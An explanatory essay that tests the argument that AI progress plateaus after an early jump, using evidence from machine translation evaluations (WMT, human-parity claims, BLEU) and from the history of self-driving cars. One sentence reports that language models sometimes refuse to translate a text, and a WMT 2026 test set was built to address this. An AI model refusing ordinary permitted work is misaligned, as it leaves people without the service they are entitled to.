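# Do AI capability gains plateau after a rapid first jump? Evidence from machine translation, self-driving cars and game-playing agents

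## What is the plateau argument?

The plateau argument is that progress in generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, will soon slow. People who make it reason that earlier AI systems seemed to improve very fast and then very slowly, with some failures never going away. Their usual examples are machine translation after 2016, self-driving cars after the first demonstrations, and the bots OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2. People have made versions of the argument since at least early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

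Neural networks play a part in all three examples and in generative AI. A neural network is a program built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm changes the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network in this way discovers patterns in its training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

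A language model is a neural network trained to estimate which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a passage. ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs) that OpenAI trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. In a game, the score can be whether the system won. A chatbot's answers have no built-in score, so developers use human judgements to train a reward function, which then scores the answers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described this method to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023.

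### The premises and the people who hold them

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Earlier AI systems jumped ahead, then slowed, and some of their failures stayed.
2. Generative AI has had its jump.
3. Whatever slowed the earlier systems will slow generative AI as well.
4. So generative AI will slow too, and some of its failures will stay.

Premise 3 is often unstated. Without it, the first two premises show only that some technologies have slowed after a fast start, which is uncontroversial.

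In a May 2024 Wall Street Journal column, *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam*, Christopher Mims (2024) quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying that "the core capabilities of these systems have either reached a plateau" or at least begun to improve more slowly. Marcus saw only incremental gains over the previous fourteen and a half months, roughly the time since OpenAI released GPT-4. The column used self-driving as a precedent only on the value of synthetic data, which is generated by other AI systems. Developers were turning to synthetic data because they were running short of human writing to train on. Marcus said it had not produced better self-driving technology and would not improve language models either.

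Marcus has also offered a broader reason to connect the two technologies, which supports premise 3. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that neural networks cope badly with outliers, meaning situations unlike their training examples. One of his examples is a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the driving system had not been trained on pictures of one and could not identify it. Marcus thinks language models make mistakes on slightly altered word problems for the same reason.

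The idea goes back to an experiment that Marcus described in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Leah Hoffmann's interview with him for Communications of the ACM. In the 1990s Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so the networks had never seen a 1 in the last place in training. Those networks had a single hidden layer between input and output. Premise 3 holds only if the same defect persists in networks that are vastly larger and trained on far more varied data. Marcus believes it does, and cited a paper by six Apple researchers in support.

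Sutskever made the comparison with cars a year before Marcus's remarks to Mims, but drew a milder conclusion. Patel had asked how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Sutskever warned that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate the time it needs, and offered Tesla's self-driving as a check on that optimism. He said that a Tesla looks as if it can do everything but is clearly far from reliable, and that language models might be in a similar position. Patel then asked what the reason would be if language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever answered that it would be a lack of reliability, which would leave people having to double-check every output. But he said twice that this outcome was unlikely, and predicted that the existing approach to building models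 would go "really, really far".

Maria Sukhareva makes a third statement of the argument in *The Last Mile Problem of AI*, a newsletter essay published after OpenAI released GPT-5. The title borrows a term from logistics. Moving a package from a local depot to a front door is the most expensive part of its journey, and can take longer than flying it a thousand miles, because it requires human couriers on busy streets. For self-driving cars, the last mile is handling conditions such as snow, roadworks or a big bicycle race, and a driverless taxi that fails in any of them is useless. Sukhareva places generative AI at the same stage. In her account, the great leap was from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and later models improved by less and less.

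Another version of the argument doesn't assume that progress slows. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, described self-driving cars as late "despite astounding progress". Waymo and Cruise cars had by then covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but each solved problem exposed another. A car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn how it handles windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to meet many fire engines. One Cruise car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. On this view, advances keep revealing more work to do, so forecasts that extrapolate from present abilities come out too early even when progress is fast. The post also warned that AI can still master particular tasks unexpectedly soon, as it did chess, because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

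### Late reliability and stalled capability

These writers are predicting different things, and telling their predictions apart requires distinguishing capability from reliability. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. A model that solves a certain equation in one attempt out of ten has the capability. Reliability is how consistently a system does the task, and the same model is very unreliable. The failure rate is the share of attempts, miles or sentences on which a system fails, which is 90% for this model. Engineers often count improvements in reliability in "nines". Going from 90% success to 99% adds one nine and cuts the failure rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the slow advance from each nine to the next a "march of nines".

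The weak version of the plateau argument is that generative AI will become reliable enough for demanding, unsupervised work much later than its best performances suggest. The strong version is that models will soon stop, or nearly stop, gaining new abilities. Sutskever's remarks support only the weak version, and only as a possibility. Marcus's claim about core capabilities belongs to the strong version. Sukhareva's essay combines the two, since the last mile is a problem of reliability and shrinking gains from one model to the next would be a problem of capability.

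Either version can be true without the other. Suppose a model that could do only an hour's programming in one go learns within a year to do a week's, but still invents a fact in one of every twenty answers. Reliability is then late, even though capability is growing quickly. Now suppose developers find no way to teach models anything new and spend five years removing errors from what the models already do. Capability has then stalled, but reliability may still arrive on time. Evidence for one version therefore supports the other only with further argument.

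In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and reliability separately. They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, as agents, meaning systems that take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. One set of tasks involved general research and file handling, and the other simulated customer service for an airline. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made the agents' software tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Accuracy, the average share of tasks that an agent completed, rose substantially over the period. The overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Newer models' estimates of their own chances of success were more accurate, though,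 and they broke the rules of the customer-service task less often.

That partly fits the weak version, but the score does not measure how often agents fail. One of its components is outcome consistency, which for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, because it behaves the same way every time. If its successor succeeds in four runs out of five, the consistency falls to 0.36, although the failure rate has dropped from 100% to 20%. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from raw ability. The reliability score can therefore stay nearly flat even if agents fail far less often than they used to. Nor does the nearly flat line support the strong version, since accuracy rose throughout.

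The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to the weak position but does not take the strong one. It finds that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. It also projects that investment will keep capabilities rising through 2030, with substantial uncertainty about whether present shortcomings will go away.

### Four things called a plateau

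A plateau is a long period in which performance on a stated measure barely improves. A translation system that scores 40 out of 100 in one year and 41 five years later has plateaued on that score, even if it has also become ten times cheaper and added fifty languages in that time. A claim of a plateau therefore means little without a stated measure.

A plateau claim also needs a time span. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found that plateaus in historical records of technological performance often lasted for decades. Marcus's claims in spring 2024 covered a little over a year.

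Many forecasts of a plateau assume that progress follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling. The share of households that own a refrigerator follows this curve, and its ceiling is known in advance because the share cannot pass 100%. Nobody knows the ceiling for an AI system's abilities, and a flat stretch in the record can have four different causes.

The most serious cause of a plateau is a method reaching its limit, so that adding more data and computing power brings little improvement. In the November 2024 post *CONFIRMED*, Marcus made this claim about scaling, the practice of enlarging models and their training data without changing their basic design. If that is right, further progress will require a different method.

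A score can also reach its ceiling while the system goes on improving. In April 2024 Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, plotted successive OpenAI models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Scores rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but barely changed with GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. Marcus noted that a model scoring 85% can gain at most 15 more points, and that flawed questions might put the practical limit nearer 95%. Marcus therefore added results from the New York Times word puzzle Connections, on which models were still far below good human players. Those scores also rose a lot with GPT-4 and then modestly with GPT-4 Turbo. Connections was better evidence because models could still improve on it substantially, but the results did not include GPT-2 or GPT-3, and the apparent slowdown again rested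 on the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

Researchers call the general problem benchmark saturation. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, and it saturates when scores come too close to its maximum to show further progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better model may end.

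The study's index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation. However, the index measures how close the top scores are to each other much better than how close they are to the maximum. If the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.82 with the study's standard settings. If the two scores were 50% and 48%, it would be about 0.92, although half of the test would remain unsolved. The count of 29 therefore shows on how many tests the leading models were hard to tell apart, and some of those tests may have had plenty of room left for improvement.

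Rare failures can persist even when average performance is excellent. The standard example is a car that drives well on every ordinary street but does not recognise an overturned trailer. The record looks flat if we check only whether accidents still happen, but may look steep if we count the miles between them. Marcus (2025) relies on such failures in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* and calls generative AI "a rerun" of driverless cars. Marcus grants that language models have improved quantitatively but objects that invented facts and unreliable reasoning have appeared in every one of them.

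Finally, progress may level off because people stop working on the problem. OpenAI gave up its robotics programme. Sutskever told Patel that a robotics company would have needed a very large staff to build and maintain its machines, and that even a hundred robots would have yielded too little data. OpenAI's robots did not improve after that because the company had decided to spend its money and effort elsewhere. A technical obstacle lay behind that decision, but the lack of later progress doesn't show whether more work would have overcome it.

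### The three cases in dates

Whether the argument's first premise is true depends on what happened in translation, driving and Dota 2. The table lists the early jump in each case and a few later events.

| Case | Early jump | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | September 2016: Google announces a neural-network system for Google Translate | March 2018: Microsoft researchers report human parity in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that judges rated the output on a par with human translations |
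| Self-driving cars | November 2007: driverless cars complete the Urban Challenge, a contest in a mock town run by DARPA, a US defence research agency | October 2020: Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. 2023: Waymo and Cruise cars have covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel |
| Dota 2 bots | August 2017: an OpenAI bot beats a leading professional in one-on-one play | August 2018: a team of five OpenAI bots loses to professional players. April 2019: a later version of the team beats the reigning world champions |

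## Did machine translation stall after 2016?

Machine translation kept improving after 2016, but several of the scores researchers used to track it stopped being informative around 2018. The best records come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers have publicly compared translation systems almost every year since 2006.

### From phrase tables to neural networks

Until 2016 Google Translate was a phrase-based system. Developers build such a system from a large collection of sentences and their human translations. A program finds which short runs of words in one language tend to match which runs in the other, and stores the pairs in a table with their probabilities. To translate a new sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks up possible translations of each and tries them in different orders. It scores each complete translation on how probable the phrase pairs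 are, how far the phrases have moved and how probable the resulting sentence is under a separate model of the target language, then outputs the translation with the highest weighted total.

Each of these decisions depends on a few neighbouring words, which causes errors when related words are far apart. The German sentence "Er sagte das Treffen mit den Lieferanten aus Köln ab" means "He cancelled the meeting with the suppliers from Cologne". The verb, "sagte ... ab", is split between the second word and the last. A phrase table will probably match "er sagte" to "he said".

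A neural translation system does the whole job with one network, which has two parts. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word's role in that sentence. The decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole translation y of a sentence x is the product of these steps:

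P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × ...

The first systems of this kind passed the decoder a single list of numbers for the entire sentence, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. Attention solved much of this problem. At step t, the network gives every source word j a weight αₜⱼ. The weights sum to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average Σⱼ αₜⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the encoder's list for word j. To write "cancelled", the decoder can put most of the weight on "sagte" and "ab", however many words stand between them. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention. Most later translation systems use it, as do large language models.

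### Google's 2016 result

Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google described the company's first neural system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). To test it, they sampled 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six translation directions. People fluent in both languages saw translations by the old phrase-based system, the neural system and a human side by side, and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English into Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and the human translators 5.50. From Chinese into English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64.

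Google summed this up as a cut of roughly 60% in translation errors, but nobody had counted errors. The percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed:

(neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

For Chinese into English that is 0.57 / 0.94, or about 60%. The other directions ranged from just under 60% to nearly 90%. This was a very large gain for one change of system. It also left later systems little room to improve on the same test, because the neural system's Spanish translations already scored within 0.08 points of the human translators' on a six-point scale.

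The sentences were short and simple. Raters saw each one alone, so they couldn't tell if a system gave a company different names in the first and second sentences of an article, or started referring to a woman as a man halfway through.

### The human-parity claim and its retest

Eighteen months later Microsoft announced that it had closed the gap for Chinese-to-English news translation. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared English sentences, one at a time, with the Chinese source sentences from the WMT 2017 news test and rated each translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5. The system also scored significantly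 higher than non-professional translators Microsoft had recruited online.

Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, repeated the comparison with the same translations but a different procedure. Professional translators saw a human and a machine translation, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of an entire article, and picked the better one. Some judged adequacy (how well the translation conveys the meaning of the original) and others judged fluency (how good the English is). Each row of the table is based on about 200 judgements.

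| Judgement | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The professionals showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the adequacy of single sentences, so that part of Microsoft's result held up. But once they could read the whole article, they preferred the human translations for adequacy. They preferred the human translations for fluency even sentence by sentence, so missing context was only part of the problem with the original test.

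Translators had also produced about half of the Chinese test sentences from English originals, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) re-examined the Microsoft result with all these objections in mind and found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's output.

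At WMT 2019, raters judged machine translation as good as human translation or better in three language directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) rejected most of those results but upheld parity for English into German. Even that result depended on how the translations were judged. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators read whole documents from WMT 2020 and marked every error, with heavier penalties for serious ones. From English into German, the best human translation averaged 0.75 penalty points per segment and the best machine translation 2.02. From Chinese into English, the figures were 3.43 and 5.03. Crowd workers had ranked several of the same systems about level with the human translators.

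By 2020, the best systems had caught up with good translators on the cheaper test, but on the more careful one they still made more than twice as many errors in one direction and about 50% more in the other.

### How a score can hide a plateau or invent one

Human judgement is slow, so researchers have mostly followed progress with automatic scores. The most common for two decades was BLEU, which measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words a translation shares with a human reference translation. If pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the machine's output that also occur in the reference, then

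BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote" and the system writes "The minister stepped down on Monday following the vote". The system's translation is correct, but the two sentences share no run of three words, so p₃, p₄ and the score are all zero. Researchers compute BLEU over thousands of sentences, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Even a flawless translator scores far below 100, and nobody knows how far. Once most sentences are roughly right, further improvements may consist of choices that the reference translator made differently, and these barely change the BLEU score.

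The record score on the most popular English–German test followed that pattern. It was 26.3 with Google's 2016 system, 28.4 with the first transformer, 35.0 in 2018 and 35.1 in 2021. The plateau on this test after 2018 is probably the closest match to the stall that people remember. But error counts from WMT 2020 show that systems still had a lot of room for improvement.

BLEU can also rise even when translations don't improve. In one of Google's 2016 experiments, an extra round of training designed to raise scores directly lifted English–French BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

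Newer metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings, and they have a similar defect. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among several candidate translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later used the human results to show how large the distortion was. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used two metrics as its training signal, came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair, but human annotators gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 out of 100. Systems in that test tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and the metrics could not check which variety of Arabic they were scoring.

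Researchers increasingly use large language models to judge translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its latest translation models, includes figures from WMT's 2026 comparison of automatic judges with human ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people, a variant of BLEU scored 0.57 on individual passages and the best language models scored 0.74. The gap was much smaller for ranking whole systems, 0.89 against 0.92. The older scores can still be used to tell a good system from a poor one, but they are weak evidence about whether particular sentences have improved.

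### What general language models changed

Dedicated neural translation systems learned mainly from sentences paired with their translations, and few such pairs exist for most languages. General large language models learn from ordinary text in many languages, along with any translations in their training data. They can also process a whole document at once and follow instructions about tone or terminology.

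In WMT's 2024 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs, although it was a general-purpose model. The larger 2025 evaluation covered 60 systems, and people judged the output for 16 language pairs. In most pairs, professional translators marked each error and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or among the best, for 14 of the 16.

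| Languages | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

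Different people judged each pair, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Human translations were available for 15 of the pairs. At least one machine scored significantly higher than the human translators in nine of them, and the human translators beat every machine in five. In the remaining pair, English to Korean, the best machines tied with the human translators. Abundant training text helps explain some of this but not all, since Japanese has plenty of it and Bhojpuri has little. The Maasai result isn't evidence of parity, because annotators found nearly every translation unusable, including the human one, and hardly agreed with one another.

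WMT paid professionals for its human translations, but Kocmi and colleagues note that these were not checked as thoroughly as a sworn document or a published novel. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that careful revision makes a big difference. Its automatic judge gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3 among the entries, while translations that people had post-edited, or revised from a draft, averaged 1.3. These ranks don't rest on human judgement, but they fit the view that machines now translate better than a professional's first draft and worse than a carefully revised translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that current systems surpass the human reference on accuracy, and that the ranking of systems changes with the method of evaluation.

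Dedicated translation systems have lost their lead to large language models, but they still outperform some of them in some languages. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. This is true of the best language models, but an online service that WMT anonymised as ONLINE-B outscored Anthropic's Claude 4 in Serbian, Estonian and Icelandic. Many specialised systems are also now language models themselves, and most teams that entered in 2025 built on one. *Best LLM for translation* (LLM Reference, 2026) lists average ranks from WMT's 2026 human evaluation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best of these, at 4.8. Alibaba's translation model Qwen-MT-Lumen follows at 6.8, ahead of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 8.6.

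All these results come from tests that the organisers keep making harder. For 2025 they used a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and video transcripts they had collected. They took their English news from opinion pieces because columnists write in a more complex style than reporters. They also gave the systems automatic transcripts of speech that contained mistakes. The best system for Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction, which the organisers had not filtered for difficulty, and 71.0 on speech. For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, scoring 90 or more, but even the best single system often scored lower, so a user who has to choose one system in advance will often miss the best translation available.

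For the 2026 test, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new target languages, including Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and instructions that systems would have to follow while translating. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, calls an extended version of the 2024 test mostly "solved" by the top systems and says the 2026 test is significantly harder. In Tencent's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.2 on an older test of translation to and from English but 89.5 on the 2026 test, even with Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi left out. Someone who saw only each year's top score could easily mistake the effect of harder tests for a slowdown.

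### The failures of 2017, checked again

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, is the best-known list of the new technology's weaknesses. Two were technical. Attention weights did not always show which words corresponded, and a wider search for the most probable translation could make the output worse. Any user might notice the other four, which make a fair test of the claim that early weaknesses never go away.

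The most dramatic weakness was the amount of training data neural systems needed. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems on English–Spanish collections of different sizes. With about 400,000 words, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 386 million words, the neural system led by 31.1 to 28.4. These results suggested that neural translation would be of little use for most of the world's languages.

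Machine translation of lower-resource languages has improved a great deal. A system that learned only from the available translated sentences could not have achieved the 2025 results for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. *Hy-MT3* covers 64 lower-resource languages that Tencent's previous models did not support. When these languages were paired with English, the largest new model scored 92.7 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for its predecessor and 79.4 for the commercial service Microsoft Translator. Two language models did the scoring, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also among the systems tested and ranked first. A separate judge built by OpenAI put the three systems in the same order, with scores of 87.2, 67.4 and 78.4 respectively. The translation company RWS says in *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026) that quality in low-resource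 languages has roughly doubled across the models it tested, but that gaps remain in the hardest ones. Maasai is one of the hardest, and in 2025 systems often produced Swahili instead, which is from a different language family.

Neural systems were also weak on unfamiliar subjects. One that Koehn and Knowles trained on medical documents translated the German for "Look around you" as the title of a European Medicines Agency work programme. Their phrase-based system left words untranslated, so readers could at least see that something had gone wrong. General language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, and such extreme mistakes have become rare. Specialist vocabulary still causes errors. At WMT 2025, two tests of English-to-Icelandic translation, one on sports reporting and the other on European legal terms, both found serious problems. An anonymous online service, ONLINE-G,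 came first on the legal terms, ahead of every language model.

By 2017, translation systems could split an unknown word into familiar pieces. Koehn and Knowles found that neural translation handled the rarest words better than phrase-based translation did, but remained weak on uncommon verbs with many endings. In 2025, testers who gave systems deliberately difficult English sentences to translate into Russian still found misused verb forms, along with word order carried over from the English.

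Long sentences have largely stopped being a problem. In 2017, neural systems translated sentences of more than about 60 words worse than phrase-based systems did. The passages in the 2025 evaluation averaged roughly 100 words or more, and systems received them as parts of complete documents. There is little evidence on whether translations stay consistent over a whole book. The English fiction in the 2025 evaluation was two chapters of one amateur story, and for two language pairs annotators saw no more than 12 sentences at a time.

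In 2017, machine translation systems invented content mainly when they had too little training data or were translating a subject they weren't trained on, and this problem has proved harder to fix. Tencent examined 5,000 translations of real-world text by its previous large model and found that 21.2% left something out or added something that was not in the original. Tencent reports that its new model cuts that share by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%. This is a developer's measurement of its own product, but a fall of that size between two models released in 2026 is hard to call slow progress. The remaining share is still well above zero, and a reader who doesn't know the source language cannot tell which translations are affected. Language models also sometimes refuse to translate a text at all, a new failure that one of the test sets at WMT 2026 addressed.

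Koehn and Knowles did not list idiom or literary style, perhaps because systems in 2017 had more basic problems. Kocmi and colleagues report a small study in which a researcher with translation experience reread 40 documents in Serbian and marked passages that departed from the English wording, kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.6% in Gemini's and about 1% in GPT-4.1's. A lower-ranked system, GemTrans, reached 5.7% but made many grammatical mistakes. Passages with errors made up 5.8% of the words in Gemini's translation and 7.8% in the human one. One reader's opinion of 40 documents is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that machines can't translate idiomatically. As for style, fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text in 2025. The organisers suspect this is partly because annotators who look for errors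 may give full marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

### What professional translators still correct

Professional translators now spend much of their time revising machine output, and their corrections have moved from grammar towards judgement. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who once received a machine translation that rendered "HIP's asthma program", from a health insurer called HIP, as Spanish for "asthma of the hip". In 2025, ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly without seeing the rest of the brochure. It did less well with a public notice that compared water pollution to rubber ducks, which it translated literally. Livingstone's Mexican colleague had replaced the ducks with toys in general, because rubber ducks do not have the same place in Mexican culture.

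Translators also check names and technical terms, restore omitted text and correct gender errors. A man or a woman could say "I was pleased" in English, but Russian and Serbian often require a masculine or feminine form. Most systems in the 2025 evaluation favoured the masculine.

In some commercial work, revised machine output now beats a translation written from scratch. Search Engine Journal's *AI Workflows Outscored Human Translators In 4 Of 6 Content Types* describes a blind comparison of English-to-Chinese work by two firms that sell such services. Human translators working alone scored highest on informational and search-optimised text. A language model's draft with human corrections scored highest on technical text, product interfaces, marketing and user-generated content. On marketing copy, the corrected draft scored 75.9 and the human translation 53.7.

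The translation company Translated has measured for years how long its editors take to correct machine output. According to OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years*, the average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to around 2 seconds, while editors need about 1 second a word to review another person's translation. By this measure, Translated's systems have closed roughly 60% of the gap with human translators. Translated already reported about 2 seconds in 2022, so most of the improvement would have come during the supposed stall. Editing time would also have fallen little since 2022, but two or three published figures are too few to settle that.

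### Which kind of plateau was it?

Of the four things people call a plateau, a score reaching its ceiling best describes machine translation from 2017 to 2022, at least for news in widely spoken languages. By 2018, raters judging single sentences found little difference in quality between the best systems and human translators, and BLEU on the standard English–German test stayed at 35 for three years. Meanwhile, professionals who read whole documents still found many more errors in machine translations than in human ones, and editing times were falling.

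The view that the existing method was reaching its limit also has some merit. Systems that translated one sentence at a time could not keep a document consistent, and most languages had too few translated sentences to learn from. Language models eased both constraints because they read more context and learn from ordinary text. Defenders of the plateau argument can fairly say that translation needed a second change of method to keep improving as it did. But that change came within about six years of the first, and it grew out of the transformer, which translation researchers invented in 2017.

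Work on machine translation has continued since 2016, but rare failures persist. Translations in 2026 still contain invented sentences and wrong names, though less often than in 2017.

The score plateau has ended in the most important sense. In 2025, professional judges rated machine translations above WMT's human translations in nine of 15 language pairs, on harder texts than those of 2018. No test ran unchanged through the decade, so it is impossible to say whether improvement was faster before or after 2022. The first premise of the plateau argument is therefore half right about translation. The jump of 2016 was real and some failures of the 2016 systems persist, but the slowdown was largely in the scores rather than in translation quality.

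## Did self-driving cars stall after the first demonstrations?

Self-driving cars arrived years later than their makers forecast, but they kept improving in the meantime. Between 2020 and 2022, very few cars carried passengers without a human driver. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, drove more than 200 times as many driverless miles in 2025 as in 2022.

### From the desert to public roads

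In March 2004 DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles, in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile course and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck on an embankment after a little over 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. The best result went from about 5% of the course to all of it in nineteen months.

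DARPA's desert races left out most of what makes driving hard. Each team got the route as a list of coordinates, and the vehicles met no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The 2007 Urban Challenge added other cars and traffic rules, but no pedestrians.

Google hired several of the leading competitors and started its own project in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads in California, with a person ready to take over. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* counts 14 crashes in the 2.1 million miles that Google's cars drove themselves between 2012 and 2016. In most of these crashes, another vehicle rear-ended a stationary Google car. An engineer was always aboard, so the record doesn't show how many other crashes the engineers prevented.

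The best public measure of progress during the supposed stall is the distance driven between disengagements, when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Google and later Waymo reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles an average of about 1,200 miles in 2015, 5,100 in 2016, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. The average fell to about 8,000 in 2021, when Waymo began carrying passengers in San Francisco. Companies chose their own test roads and decided which disengagements to report, so the figures are poor for comparing companies, but a more than twentyfold rise at one company from 2015 to 2020 is hard to reconcile with a stall.

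### What companies forecast

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo began a trial with selected families near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive |
| General Motors, 2017: its subsidiary Cruise will run driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Cruise postponed the launch and opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
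| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
| Ford, 2016: a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel will be in mass production | 2021 | Ford never produced it |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary |

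The closest to a success was Waymo's service near Phoenix, which opened to the public in October 2020, but it was tiny. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 miles without them from January 2019 to September 2020.

The forecasts were wrong partly because a good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Google car in about 2014 and had thought the technology was very close. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every thousand miles will give a perfect ride nearly every time, but a fleet of such cars would make hundreds of dangerous mistakes a day.

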